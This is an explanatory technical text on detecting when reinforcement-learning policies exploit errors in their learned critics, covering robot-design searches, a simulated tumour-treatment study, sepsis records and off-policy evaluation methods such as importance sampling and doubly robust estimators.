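The predicted gain is the actual gain plus the change in the critic's error. If the prediction rises from 100 to 130 and the return rises from 80 to 95, 15 points of the predicted gain are real and 15 are new error. The critic was already 20 points too high at the start, so that part of the gap isn't evidence about what has happened since. For this reason, Wahi recommends reporting how much the gap has changed from the baseline. Wahi also recommends reporting both scores, because the gap alone depends on the units and zero point of each.

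Training has changed the critic as well as the policy, so new error is not necessarily exploitation. Evaluating the new policy with the old critic separates the two changes. Suppose the old critic predicts a return of 140 for the new policy, while the new critic predicts 130. Changing the policy raised the old critic's prediction by 40 points but the actual return by only 15, so it added 25 points of error. Retraining the critic then removed 10 of them. The full 25 points might be exploitation, but comparing each policy only with the critic saved alongside it would show an increase in error of just 15.

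### Reading the two returns together

The split requires both returns to be in the same units and to come from comparable states, as in the rollout procedure above. If their scales differ, whether each return rises or falls is still informative.

| Predicted | Actual | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The policy has improved. Part of the predicted gain may still be error. |
| Rising | Flat | The critic's error is growing. This may be early exploitation. |
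| Rising | Falling | The critic ranks the two checkpoints in the wrong order. Exploitation is a leading suspect. |
| Flat | Rising | The critic has missed an improvement, or an earlier overestimate is shrinking. |
| Flat | Flat | Training has converged or is stuck. Any gap is old. |
| Flat | Falling | The critic has missed a decline. It may be out of date or insensitive to what changed. |
| Falling | Rising | The critic is correcting an overestimate or becoming too pessimistic. |
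| Falling | Flat | As above, but the policy has not benefited yet. |
| Falling | Falling | The policy has got worse and the critic reflects it. Look at data, exploration and stability. |

Each row has exceptions. For instance, when both returns rise, extra overestimation may be a harmless side effect. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) made the critic's targets greedier, which tends to inflate them. In many simulated tasks, most of the performance gain came at settings with little or no overestimation. In some others, overestimation seemed to help by encouraging the policy to try new actions.

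A policy can be exploiting its critic even when the true return and the critic's estimate both fall. When Bakshi and Bose made the drawer-opening planner search harder against a scorer trained on 500 computer-generated labels, the true return fell from 707 to 504 and the scorer's estimate for the completed episode rose. With 300 labels from a person, the true return fell from 851 to 216, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, and the scorer's estimate fell too. Bakshi and Bose think the planner kept choosing plans that scored well at the time and replacing them a step later, so the completed episode never matched what the plans had predicted. To detect this, a tester has to record the prediction for each plan when the planner chooses it, as well as the estimate for the completed episode.

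The "actual" column must also contain the specified return. *OGPO* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, used a reward of −1 for every step until the task was complete. Suppose episodes last at most 400 steps. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time in 200 steps has an average undiscounted return of −210, while one that succeeds 90% of the time in 150 steps has −175. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the return even though the success rate falls, so a critic that predicts a rise in return is correct.

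### Optimised robot bodies

Bohlinger and Peters froze the policy and critic networks before searching for better robot bodies, so the policy was not learning and the critic could not go out of date. Changes in the critic's error therefore came from the bodies the search chose. The search followed the gradient of the critic's prediction with respect to the body's parameters, each scaled to run from −1 to 1 with the standard body at 0. One version subtracted a penalty of 100 times the mean squared distance from the standard body. The penalty acts as a soft *trust region*, an area around a reference point where the search can rely on the critic.

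The table gives averages over three starting bodies for each robot: the four-legged Go2, the MIT Humanoid and the six-legged Golem.

| Robot | Trust region | Predicted, start to end | Return at start | After 20 iterations | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 | Yes | 2.4 to 5.8 | 27.6 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| Go2 | No | 2.4 to 6.2 | 27.6 | 14.1 | 8.7 |
| Humanoid | Yes | 2.3 to 5.4 | 0.2 | 29.6 | 31.4 |
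| Humanoid | No | 2.3 to 5.6 | 0.2 | 14.3 | 2.4 |
| Golem | Yes | 0.6 to 5.2 | 2.3 | 17.7 | 20.0 |
| Golem | No | 0.6 to 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

Without the trust region, all three predictions ended slightly higher than with it, and all three returns ended far lower. For the humanoid and Golem, returns rose at first and then fell most of the way back. Intermediate checkpoints matter because someone who compared only the first and last of these bodies would have seen both the prediction and the return rise and concluded that the search was working.

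Subtracting the Go2's measured return from its predicted return is meaningless because the two are calculated differently. The prediction is a discounted return averaged over stored states from many bodies, while the measured return is an undiscounted sum over an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Bohlinger and Peters' reward weights allow at most 0.062 points per step. With their discount factor of 0.99, a discounted return is therefore at most $0.062/(1-0.99) = 6.2$, while the sum over an episode is at most 62. In the search without a trust region, the subtraction gives −25.2 at the start and −2.5 at the end, but this change doesn't show that the critic became more accurate.

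Converting an undiscounted return into a discounted value requires knowing when the rewards arrived. A return of 8.7 could come from 0.0087 points on each of 1,000 steps, for a discounted value of 0.87. It could also come from 0.058 points on each of the first 150 steps, followed by a fall and no further reward, for a discounted value of 4.5.

The predicted value and the return can be roughly compared as percentages of their maximums. Without the trust region, the Go2's predicted value reached the maximum that any policy could earn, while the robot collected 14% of the maximum reward. With the trust region, the prediction was 94% of its maximum and the return was 67%. The critic therefore probably overestimated the value in the successful search too, which is another reason not to infer exploitation from a gap alone.

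The rise in return also doesn't show that the critic guided the successful search well. Bohlinger and Peters ran a version that ignored the critic and only moved each body towards the standard one. Over ten starting bodies, this raised the Go2's return by 19.6 points on average, compared with 20.6 when the search also used the critic. The figures for the other two robots were similarly close. The critic's own contribution was easier to see when the search began at the standard body, where it raised the Go2's return from 41.1 to 42.0. The trust region prevented the collapse, but most of the improvement came from returning to the standard body, which human engineers had already designed well.

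### Random bodies and disagreement among critic heads

The critic did not simply overrate all unusual bodies. Bohlinger and Peters checked this by drawing three random bodies for each robot and scaling how far each differed from the standard body. As the difference grew from a quarter to half, three quarters and all of its full size, the Go2's average return fell from 40.1 to 36.7, 29.5 and 19.0, and the critic's prediction fell from 5.60 to 5.33, 4.13 and 2.35. The critic was less sensitive for the humanoid, whose return dropped from 27.9 to 13.1 between a quarter and half of the full difference while the prediction barely moved, from 5.32 to 5.24.

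They also scaled up the design changes found by the search with the trust region, which moves the body further in the direction the search had chosen. The critic's prediction is the average of its three output heads, and the last column shows how much the heads disagreed.

| Robot | Change multiplied by | Predicted | Return | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 | 2 | 6.02 | 42.4 | 0.12 |
| Go2 | 3 | 5.98 | 42.4 | 0.12 |
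| Go2 | 5 | 4.52 | 38.6 | 0.61 |
| Go2 | 8 | 1.60 | 0.7 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 5.46 | 31.4 | 0.01 |
| Humanoid | 3 | 5.48 | 30.6 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 4.4 | 0.16 |
| Golem | 2 | 5.20 | 21.2 | 0.08 |
| Golem | 3 | 5.34 | 9.6 | 0.23 |
| Golem | 5 | 2.20 | 5.0 | 1.26 |

On the Go2, the critic's prediction dropped before the return collapsed, so there was no sign of exploitation in that direction. On Golem, the return fell by more than half as the multiple increased from 2 to 3, while the prediction rose.

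Golem also allows a rough comparison at equal distance. Across the three robots, the optimised designs differed from the standard body by between 0.027 and 0.042 per parameter on average, so tripling the change gives at most about 0.13. A random body at a quarter of the full difference averages 0.125. The random Golem bodies at that distance had an average return of 18.7 and a predicted value of 4.76. The optimised direction gave a return of 9.6 and a predicted value of 5.34. The critic ranked them the wrong way round, and the optimised body was the worse one. (An average over hundreds of parameters can hide a few large changes, so the distances may be less equal than they look.)

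Bohlinger and Peters describe rising disagreement among the heads as a possible warning signal. On the Go2, disagreement jumped to 0.61 while the return was still 38.6. A threshold of about 0.14 would have flagged every collapse in the table, and the Go2 shortly before its collapse, without flagging any other body. But a threshold is easy to pick after seeing the returns, and the margin is narrow, since disagreement of 0.12 was harmless on the Go2 and 0.16 accompanied a collapse on the humanoid. When Bohlinger and Peters used disagreement to limit the search, it was still low on some bodies that failed catastrophically.

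### The tumour-treatment study

The cause of a collapse is harder to establish when the critic trains alongside the policy. Dimitrov and Spigler (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, simulated a tumour with drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells, where the policy sets the dose. Their hand-built teacher waits while the two kinds of cell compete, then gives the maximum dose, then holds the dose at a quarter of the maximum. A patient counts as cured if, for 200 days, the tumour stays below 5% of the largest size its environment can support, with resistant cells in the minority.

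A network that imitated the teacher cured all 30 test cases. Dimitrov and Spigler then continued training it with soft actor-critic, and its cure rate fell to zero within 1,000 updates. The new policy gave a low dose from the start and kept the tumour stable at about 30% of its maximum size. Two other actor-critic methods failed in the same way, including one that penalised departures from the imitated policy.

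To find out why, they followed one of the teacher's successful treatments and, in each state, compared the values that the collapsed policy's critic gave to the teacher's dose and to the policy's own dose. The critic gave the policy's dose a higher value in 96% of states, and in 94.8% over ten random starting conditions. The difference in value averaged 1.83 in the phase where the teacher holds a steady dose and 0.35 in the waiting phase.

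Dimitrov and Spigler say that their evidence is consistent with a faulty critic having steered the policy away from the cure, but does not prove it. Training moves an actor towards the actions that its critic scores highest, so the critic will usually score the actor's own choice above an alternative, whether or not the critic is accurate. The critic's ranking could also be correct, because it estimates the value of giving a dose once and then following the *collapsed* policy. A single day at the teacher's dose may achieve little if the policy goes back to its own dose the next day.

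The missing test is to restore the simulator to each of these states, try each dose, let the collapsed policy continue, and compare the returns. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald made this kind of comparison in the auction, between the values of winning and losing under the saved policy.

Another possibility, given the timing, is that the critic damaged the policy before the critic had learned much. Imitation trained only the actor, so the critic probably had to learn its values from scratch. Damage from an undertrained critic is different from a policy exploiting the weak points of a mature one.

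### What would support a charge of exploitation

Every critic has errors. To attribute a failure to exploitation, one needs evidence that optimisation led the policy to them:

- *Optimised inputs do worse than random ones at the same distance.* If both do equally badly, the critic is simply unreliable that far from its data.
- *The critic's error grows with optimisation.* More steps, more candidates or a weaker penalty should all increase it.
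- *The ranking inverts.* The critic gives the optimised input a higher value than an alternative that earns more.
- *An accurate critic removes the failure.* This requires changing the critic and nothing else.

*Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, 2026) tests critics against exact values. In its two-dimensional task, each action moves a point, and the action's value is minus the point's remaining distance from a goal. Several critics were trained on actions inside a small disk, and each then picked the action it scored highest from the same pool of 256 candidates, most of which lay outside the disk. One critic had been trained to distinguish goals that an action leads to from unrelated ones. The exact value of its choice was on average 0.978 below that of the best candidate, compared with 0.570 for a random pick. As the pool grew, the critic's score for its choice rose while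 the exact value fell.

Selecting from the same pools with a critic trained on Bellman targets gave a shortfall of only 0.078. The score that failed was not a prediction of return, so there was no value gap to measure, but comparing rankings still revealed the problem.

Some growth in error is a mathematical consequence of optimising harder. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) considers policies formed by multiplying each action's original probability by $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the critic's estimate of the action's value and a larger $\beta$ makes the policy follow the critic more closely. If the critic's errors are no larger than $\varepsilon$, the paper's bound on how far they can move the policy grows exponentially in $\beta\varepsilon$. Suppose two actions are equally good and equally likely under the original policy, but the critic's errors on them are +0.1 and −0.1. The overrated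 action becomes 1.2 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$, 7.4 times at $\beta = 10$, and about 400 times at $\beta = 30$.

Bakshi and Bose knew the true reward, so they could replace the critic with it. On the drawer task, the imitated policy had a return of 898 without any search. Hard search starting from that policy lowered the return to 504 with the scorer trained on 500 labels but raised it to 1,090 with the true reward, so the loss came from the scorer.

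*OGPO* made a partial replacement by changing the critic's inputs. A policy that received camera images learned well when its critic had direct access to object positions, but not when the critic also received only images. This suggests that the critic caused the failure, although it may have been too uninformative to help rather than wrong in places that the policy exploited. Plotting predicted and actual return during the failed runs would help separate these explanations, since exploitation should raise the predicted return but not the actual return.

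### Rival explanations

A *stale* critic still predicts the returns of an earlier policy. Suppose the toy robot's critic was trained when the robot took only one-metre strides, so it correctly predicted a return of 2.71 from the start of the dry track. If the policy now takes one stride and then lunges, its return is 2.35 and the gap is 0.36. You can check for staleness by taking the new policy's first action and then letting the *old* policy finish. Here this returns 2.71, as predicted, so the critic was right about the old policy. If the return still fell short, the critic would be wrong about the action itself.

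Noise can also produce a gap, as when someone saves many checkpoints and reports the one with the highest prediction. Rollouts from new random seeds show whether the return has really fallen. The same selection effect may explain errors among a critic's highest predictions. In *The Time Value of Evolution*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2027) trained a critic to predict how much a trading program would improve through further mutations. On 23,040 states not used in its training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.597 with the actual improvement. When they divided the states into fifths by prediction, the critic ranked the five groups correctly but overpredicted the improvement in the top fifth.

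That pattern would fit exploitation, but noise would also produce it, and the training targets could too. For each program, the researchers tried up to five rounds of mutations and based the target on the *best* result anywhere in the resulting tree. The actual improvement came from a single path, which would usually miss the best result, so even a critic that learned the targets perfectly would overestimate the improvement. The case for exploitation would be stronger if the error in the top group grew over successive rounds of policy training.

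Poor exploration can keep returns low even when the critic doesn't overestimate values. In Dimitrov and Spigler's study, soft actor-critic trained from scratch recorded no cures in three runs, and a policy that never cures gives its critic no example of the reward for curing. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) traces the poor returns of small policy networks largely to the data they collected. The small policies' critics underestimated values, and their actions varied less. Lowering the critic's predictions, a common remedy when a policy exploits its critic, would probably have made these policies worse.

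The search method itself can lower the return, even when there are no critic errors to exploit. On the simulated hopper, hard search lowered the return from 468 to 356 with Bakshi and Bose's learned scorer, and from 575 to 396 with the true reward. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead, and the hopper often fell later than that.

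## What can be learned without running the policy?

Nobody can return a patient to an earlier state to run the test missing from the tumour study. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, list expense, risk, ethics and law as reasons for not running a policy. With robots, the obstacle is often labour, because someone has to reset the objects and watch every attempt. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, describe real-world comparisons as often infeasible for routine choices such as when to stop training. A company with years of customer logs may also be unwilling to try a new policy on customers without some estimate of its quality.

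*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a failure in which learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. The study used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. In the records, most of the sickest patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, while almost none had gone untreated. Because there was so little data on withholding treatment, its estimated value was higher than that of treatments with known poor results.

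A doctor would reject that advice at once. It is harder to find a calculation on the records that would have revealed the mistake.

### What a small Bellman error hides

Training already computes temporal-difference errors, so the Bellman error costs almost nothing to monitor, but predictions that are consistent from one step to the next can still be wrong. In their 2022 paper on the subject, Fujimoto and colleagues explain why by writing the critic as the true value plus a value error, $Q = Q^\pi + \Delta$. Because $Q^\pi$ satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, the rewards cancel and the Bellman error becomes

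$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right].$$

If the critic is 100 points too high everywhere and $\gamma = 0.99$, the Bellman error is $100 - 99 = 1$. If each prediction is instead 1 point too high or 1 point too low at random, the Bellman error also has an average size of 1, although the value errors are a hundred times smaller. More generally, when the Bellman error along the policy's own path has an average size of 1, the average size of the value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

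An overestimate confined to one region is more dangerous than a uniform one. If the critic is 100 points too high throughout the region and accurate elsewhere, the Bellman error inside the region is again only 1. The error is −99 on transitions into the region, but the dataset may contain few or none of these.

Missing data can hide the error completely. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states in which every reward, and so every true value, is 0. The dataset contains one transition, from the first state to the second, and no action taken in the second. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a critic that outputs 99 for the first state and 100 for the second has a Bellman error on the data of $99 - 0.99 \times 100 = 0$. The error is also 0 if the critic outputs any number $C$ for the first state and $C/\gamma$ for the second. But if the critic correctly outputs 0 for the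 first state and outputs −100 for the second, the Bellman error on the data is 99.

To find out whether this matters in practice, they trained value functions for expert policies on five simulated robots, using data from noisier versions of each expert. One method, Bellman residual minimisation, reduces the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, moves each prediction towards a target that it holds fixed for a while. These are the results on the noisiest datasets, with value error as a fraction of the policy's average true value and Bellman error as a mean square:

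| Robot | Bellman error, residual minimisation | Value error, residual minimisation | Bellman error, fitted Q | Value error, fitted Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35.38 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

In every row, fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error more than a hundred times higher than residual minimisation did, but its value error was at least a third lower. Residual minimisation can reduce the Bellman error by adjusting its prediction for the next step, which the data may not constrain, as in the two-state example.

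Bellman error correlated strongly with value error when Fujimoto and colleagues compared only value functions from the same method, using data from the policy itself. It is therefore more useful for monitoring a familiar training method than for comparing two critics, and a low Bellman error is not evidence that a critic is right.

### Reweighting recorded episodes

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's return from episodes that another policy collected. One form, *importance sampling*, doesn't use the critic at all. It takes the recorded returns $R_i$ of $n$ episodes and gives more weight to episodes that the new policy $\pi$ would have been more likely to produce than the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ was:

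$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}$$

The environment responds to an action in the same way under both policies, so its probabilities cancel and nobody needs to know them.

Suppose each episode consists of two decisions, left or right. The behaviour policy goes left 80% of the time, and the new policy goes right 80% of the time. In 100 recorded episodes one would expect:

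| Decisions | Episodes | Return | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice | 4 | 10 | 16 | 640 |
| One of each | 32 | 4 | 1 | 128 |
| Left twice | 64 | 2 | 1/16 | 8 |

The contributions add up to 776, so the estimate is 7.76, exactly the new policy's true return. But four episodes supply 82% of it. A log of this size would contain six or more such episodes by chance about one time in five. With six of them, and 62 episodes of going left twice, the estimate is 10.96, which is higher than any episode can return.

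*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which gives 8.31 for the same log. Its estimate can never exceed the highest recorded return, but it has a bias that shrinks as the data grow. A low *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, is a common warning sign. In the table it is 9.5, so the 100 episodes provide about as much information as nine or ten from the new policy.

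The problem gets much worse in long episodes. With 13 decisions instead of two, an episode that goes right every time would have a weight of about 67 million, and the behaviour policy would produce it about once in 1.2 billion attempts.

In Gottesman and colleagues' study, patients stayed for an average of 13 four-hour intervals. The learned policy chose one definite treatment in each state, so a patient had nonzero weight in the evaluation only if the doctors had chosen the recommended treatment every time. Of the 3,855 patients kept for testing, an average of 25 had nonzero weight, and their stays averaged only 3.7 intervals. Even when the tested policy was the doctors' most common choice in each state, only 167 patients had nonzero weight.

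In one of the resulting comparisons, never giving fluids or vasopressors looked better than every other policy, including the doctors' own. The estimate for this policy counts only untreated patients, and doctors leave patients untreated when they are less ill. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* warns of a related effect. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from critical patients, so deaths among those patients get almost no weight when the tested policy withholds it. Someone choosing a policy by these estimates might therefore choose the one that treats nobody.

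The formula also assumes known behaviour probabilities, but researchers have to estimate those of doctors from the records. If a doctor acted on something the records omit, such as how the patient looked, the weights will be wrong, and no statistical test on the records can rule this out.

Instead of using these estimators, some medical studies have plotted mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. A U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the two doses agree, is not reliable evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues got the same shape for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which is enough to produce most of the curve.

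### Training a second critic to evaluate the policy

Fitted Q-evaluation needs no importance weights. It freezes the policy and trains a new critic for it, by repeatedly minimising

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a,r,s') \in D}\left(Q(s,a) - \left[r + \gamma\,\bar Q(s',a')\right]\right)^2.$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $a'$ is the frozen policy's action in the next state, and $\bar Q$ is a copy of $Q$ that stays fixed between updates. The policy's estimated return is the average of $Q$ over the start states, with the policy choosing the first action.

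The new critic is trained much like an ordinary one, except that no actor is learning at the same time, so the policy isn't pushed towards the new critic's particular errors. Researchers who use this approach keep the evaluator separate from the critic that shaped the policy. For example, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) trains three new evaluators for each policy, separately from the critic that selects treatments, and averages their predictions.

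The evaluator still has to output a value for $a'$, and if the data contain no such action, it extrapolates, as the original critic did. The toy robot's dataset contains only one-metre strides, so it gives a new evaluator no more information about the lunge than it gave the old critic.

Even a log that contains every action can give poor estimates if it hardly contains the situations a policy leads to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests fitted Q-evaluation on a choice among discount policies whose true values are known. On a log from a single policy that randomised over all the actions, the estimates had a correlation of −0.04 with the true values. The best policy made 75% of its visits to reference discounts below the log's first percentile. Its estimate was 0.23 too low, while the true values of all the candidates spanned only 0.34. Importance sampling did no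 better on this log, with an effective sample size of about 1.5 out of 500 episodes. With a log that mixed several past policies, the error of fitted Q-evaluation for the best policy shrank to −0.03.

The evaluator underestimated the best policy, so someone relying on it would have rejected that policy. Gaps in the data can also hide a policy's strengths.

### Combining weights and value estimates

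The *doubly robust* estimator starts from a fitted value function and uses the weights only to correct it. In Jiang and Li's version, each recorded episode gives an estimate that one calculates backwards from the last step:

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left[\,r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}$$

$\hat Q$ is the fitted action value, $\hat V$ is its average over the new policy's actions, and $D$ is 0 after the episode ends. The final estimate is the average of each episode's first $D$.

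Suppose there is a single decision with the same probabilities as before. The true rewards are 10 for going right and 2 for going left, while the fitted values are 9 and 2. Then $\hat V = 0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 2 = 7.6$. A recorded right turn gives $7.6 + 4 \times (10 - 9) = 11.6$, and a recorded left turn gives 7.6. In a log with 20% right turns, these average 8.4, the correct answer. Plain importance sampling also averages 8.4, but its terms are 40 and 0.5, so it needs far more data to converge.

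The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is correct if either the ratios or the fitted values are. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) derives that when both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias is governed by the product of their errors.

However, the correction needs recorded examples. If the log contains no right turns, every episode gives exactly $\hat V$. If the fitted value for going right were 90 instead of 9, the estimate would be 72.4, and no data in the log would lower it.

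Gottesman and colleagues saw this kind of inherited optimism. Their reward was 100 points for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95. At the average length of stay, a value of about 50 means that no patient dies, and the doctors' policy had a value of about 30. A model fitted to the records gave estimates for the learned policy as high as 70, which would require no deaths and stays of less than half the usual length. A doubly robust estimator that used this model gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors' policy. Without the model, the estimates were more spread out and the advantage disappeared.

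Comparing an estimate with the best achievable return, as in this calculation, takes a minute and should probably come before any more elaborate method.

### Shared errors and the best of many estimates

A standard precaution is to train the policy on one part of the data and evaluate it on the other. Jiang and Li point out that importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator are no longer guaranteed to be right on average if the policy depends on the episodes used to evaluate it. Splitting the data removes the bias that comes from reusing noise, but *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that it does not remove errors common to both parts.

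One reason models trained on separate data can make the same error is *regularisation*, the usual practice of pulling a model's estimates towards a default where data are scarce. Suppose an action is truly worth 2, an alternative is worth 4, and the default is 6. If there are few records of the first action, two models trained on separate halves of the data might both estimate its value at 5. A policy that relies on the first model would then choose the worse action, and the second model would also rate that action higher.

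Bastani and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. When they ran a published algorithm and evaluated it with the method published alongside it, the estimated gain was still around 60%. Studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22–75%. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

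That doesn't show that the real algorithms fail. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original teams established gains using new estimates that did not depend on a model. The example also involved only one-off assignments. In a longer task, the shared errors can accumulate through bootstrapping.

Using several estimators helps less than it may seem to. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four (a learned model, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimator) because they balance bias and variance differently. But the doubly robust estimator takes its value estimates from fitted Q-evaluation, so agreement between those two is weak evidence that either is accurate. When estimators disagree, it may be unclear which to believe. In *Offline RL for Adaptive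 Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation ranked different policies first out of four. Both used the policies' training data.

Choosing a policy by its estimate then brings back the optimizer's curse, this time across policies instead of actions, as *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes. If 16 checkpoints have the same true success rate and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest estimate will be about 9 points too high on average. Re-evaluating that checkpoint on new data corrects the overestimate only to the extent that the errors were noise.

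If a team can run a few policies, off-policy evaluation only has to produce a good shortlist. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a measure for this, *regret@k*, from the DOPE benchmark. It is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the best one among the estimator's top $k$. If the best policy is worth 80 and the estimator's top three are worth 60, 75 and 70, in that order, regret@1 is 20 and regret@3 is 5.

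### Disagreement between critics

One can also look for signs that a critic's output is unreliable, without estimating the return. A common method is to train several critics from different random starting weights and compare their predictions. The predictions should agree where the data constrain the critics and are likely to differ elsewhere.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, tested disagreement between two critics as a signal of prediction error on one simulated puzzle task. Each critic predicts a whole distribution of returns using flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into samples. The researchers took 128 state-action pairs kept out of training and blended each action with a random one at six levels, from 0% to 100% random. They estimated the true value of each blended action by forcing it as the first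 move, letting the policy continue, and averaging the returns from 64 rollouts. After averaging over all the pairs and eight training seeds, they found that disagreement between the critics had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the size of the prediction error across the six levels.

With six points, a rank correlation of 0.943 means that the two orderings match except for one swapped pair of neighbours. The result shows that disagreement and error both tend to grow as actions become more random. Because each point is an average, it does not show that disagreement can identify the individual actions the critics misjudge. The actions also moved in random directions, whereas an actor moves towards actions the critics overrate.

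If two critics have errors $b + u_1$ and $b + u_2$, their predictions differ by $u_1 - u_2$, because the shared error $b$ cancels. For example, if they predict 4.1 and 3.9 for the toy robot's lunge, which is worth 1.5, they differ by 0.2 while both are about 2.5 too high. *CARE-VI* (2026) makes the same point about pairs of critics. It uses separate data to check how disagreement relates to error, and it keeps a minimum uncertainty even where the critics agree perfectly.

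Critics trained in the same way are prone to the same errors. They usually have the same architecture and the same gaps in their data, so they may extrapolate in the same direction. In many algorithms they also share their targets, which *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) identifies as a serious flaw. When each critic computes its own target, one that overrates a later state comes to overrate the earlier states that lead to it, so the critics disagree about those states too. Training them all towards a shared target removes this disagreement at every update.

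Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that, with shared targets, the standard precaution of subtracting the spread from the average prediction can make this "pessimistic" estimate higher than one with no pessimism. They ran 1,000 small simulations, discarded those in which learning could diverge, and found this reversal in 221. Independent targets prevent the reversal, as they also prove, but do not make up for gaps in the data.

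Another approach is to train the critics to differ. *UNIQ* (2026) describes EDAC, an earlier method that penalises critics whose outputs change in similar directions when the action changes. This makes disagreement between critics a better signal that an action is unfamiliar.

Optimisation makes shared errors more likely to matter, because training an actor on the average of several critics most strongly favours actions that all of them overrate. If training also penalises disagreement, these actions escape the penalty. This may explain why the heads' disagreement stayed low on some of the robot bodies that failed catastrophically, and why the lowest of 20 critics' estimates could still be far too high in the 2020 hopper tests.

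### Distance from the data

Measures of *support* estimate how well the dataset covers what the policy does, without using the critics' estimates. One can estimate the probability that the behaviour policy would have chosen the policy's action, or measure the distance to the nearest recorded action in a similar state. The effective sample size gives a similar measure for whole episodes. States need the same check as actions, as the discount example showed.

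Li and colleagues also tested what they call *unsupported mass*, the probability that the critics assign to returns above the 95th percentile of returns in the dataset. Across the same six steps, its rank correlation with the prediction error was 0.886, which means the two rankings differed only by two swaps of neighbouring steps.

In the toy robot's dataset, no return exceeds 2.71, so checking predictions against that maximum would flag a prediction of 4 for the lunge. The check would miss a prediction of 2.7, although that is still far above the true 1.5. The check would also flag a policy that really is better than anything in the dataset.

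All support measures show where the critic lacks evidence, not whether it is wrong, and it can be wrong even about actions close to the data. These measures are most useful for deciding which policies are worth evaluating. Gottesman and colleagues recommend considering only treatments that doctors have given often enough to judge, and policies that stay close to existing practice. This rules out finding a treatment that nobody has tried, but they argue that old records could not have established its value anyway.

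### Choosing a critic for a real robot

*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong et al., 2026) tried many of these diagnostics together on a robot arm that had to put a marker in a holder, thread a nut onto a peg and route a cable through clips. At each decision, an imitation-trained policy proposed several short sequences of actions, and the robot carried out the one a critic scored highest. The researchers had many versions of the critic and wanted to know whether they could identify the best one from recorded episodes, without running the robot again.

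The researchers first tested whether a critic gave higher values to successful episodes than to failed ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between 125,000 and 150,000 training updates, one critic's AUROC on its own training episodes rose to 1.000. On two sets of episodes it had not trained on, its AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.897 and from 0.910 to 0.862. They kept the earlier version, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

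Recognising that a marker is about to drop out of the gripper doesn't help the robot choose a movement unless the critic also ranks the available movements correctly, so the critics also scored stored sets of proposed actions. But the robot had never carried out the alternatives, and outcomes were available only for the recorded episodes. A critic could therefore improve its result by distinguishing easy situations from hard ones, without choosing better actions in any of them.

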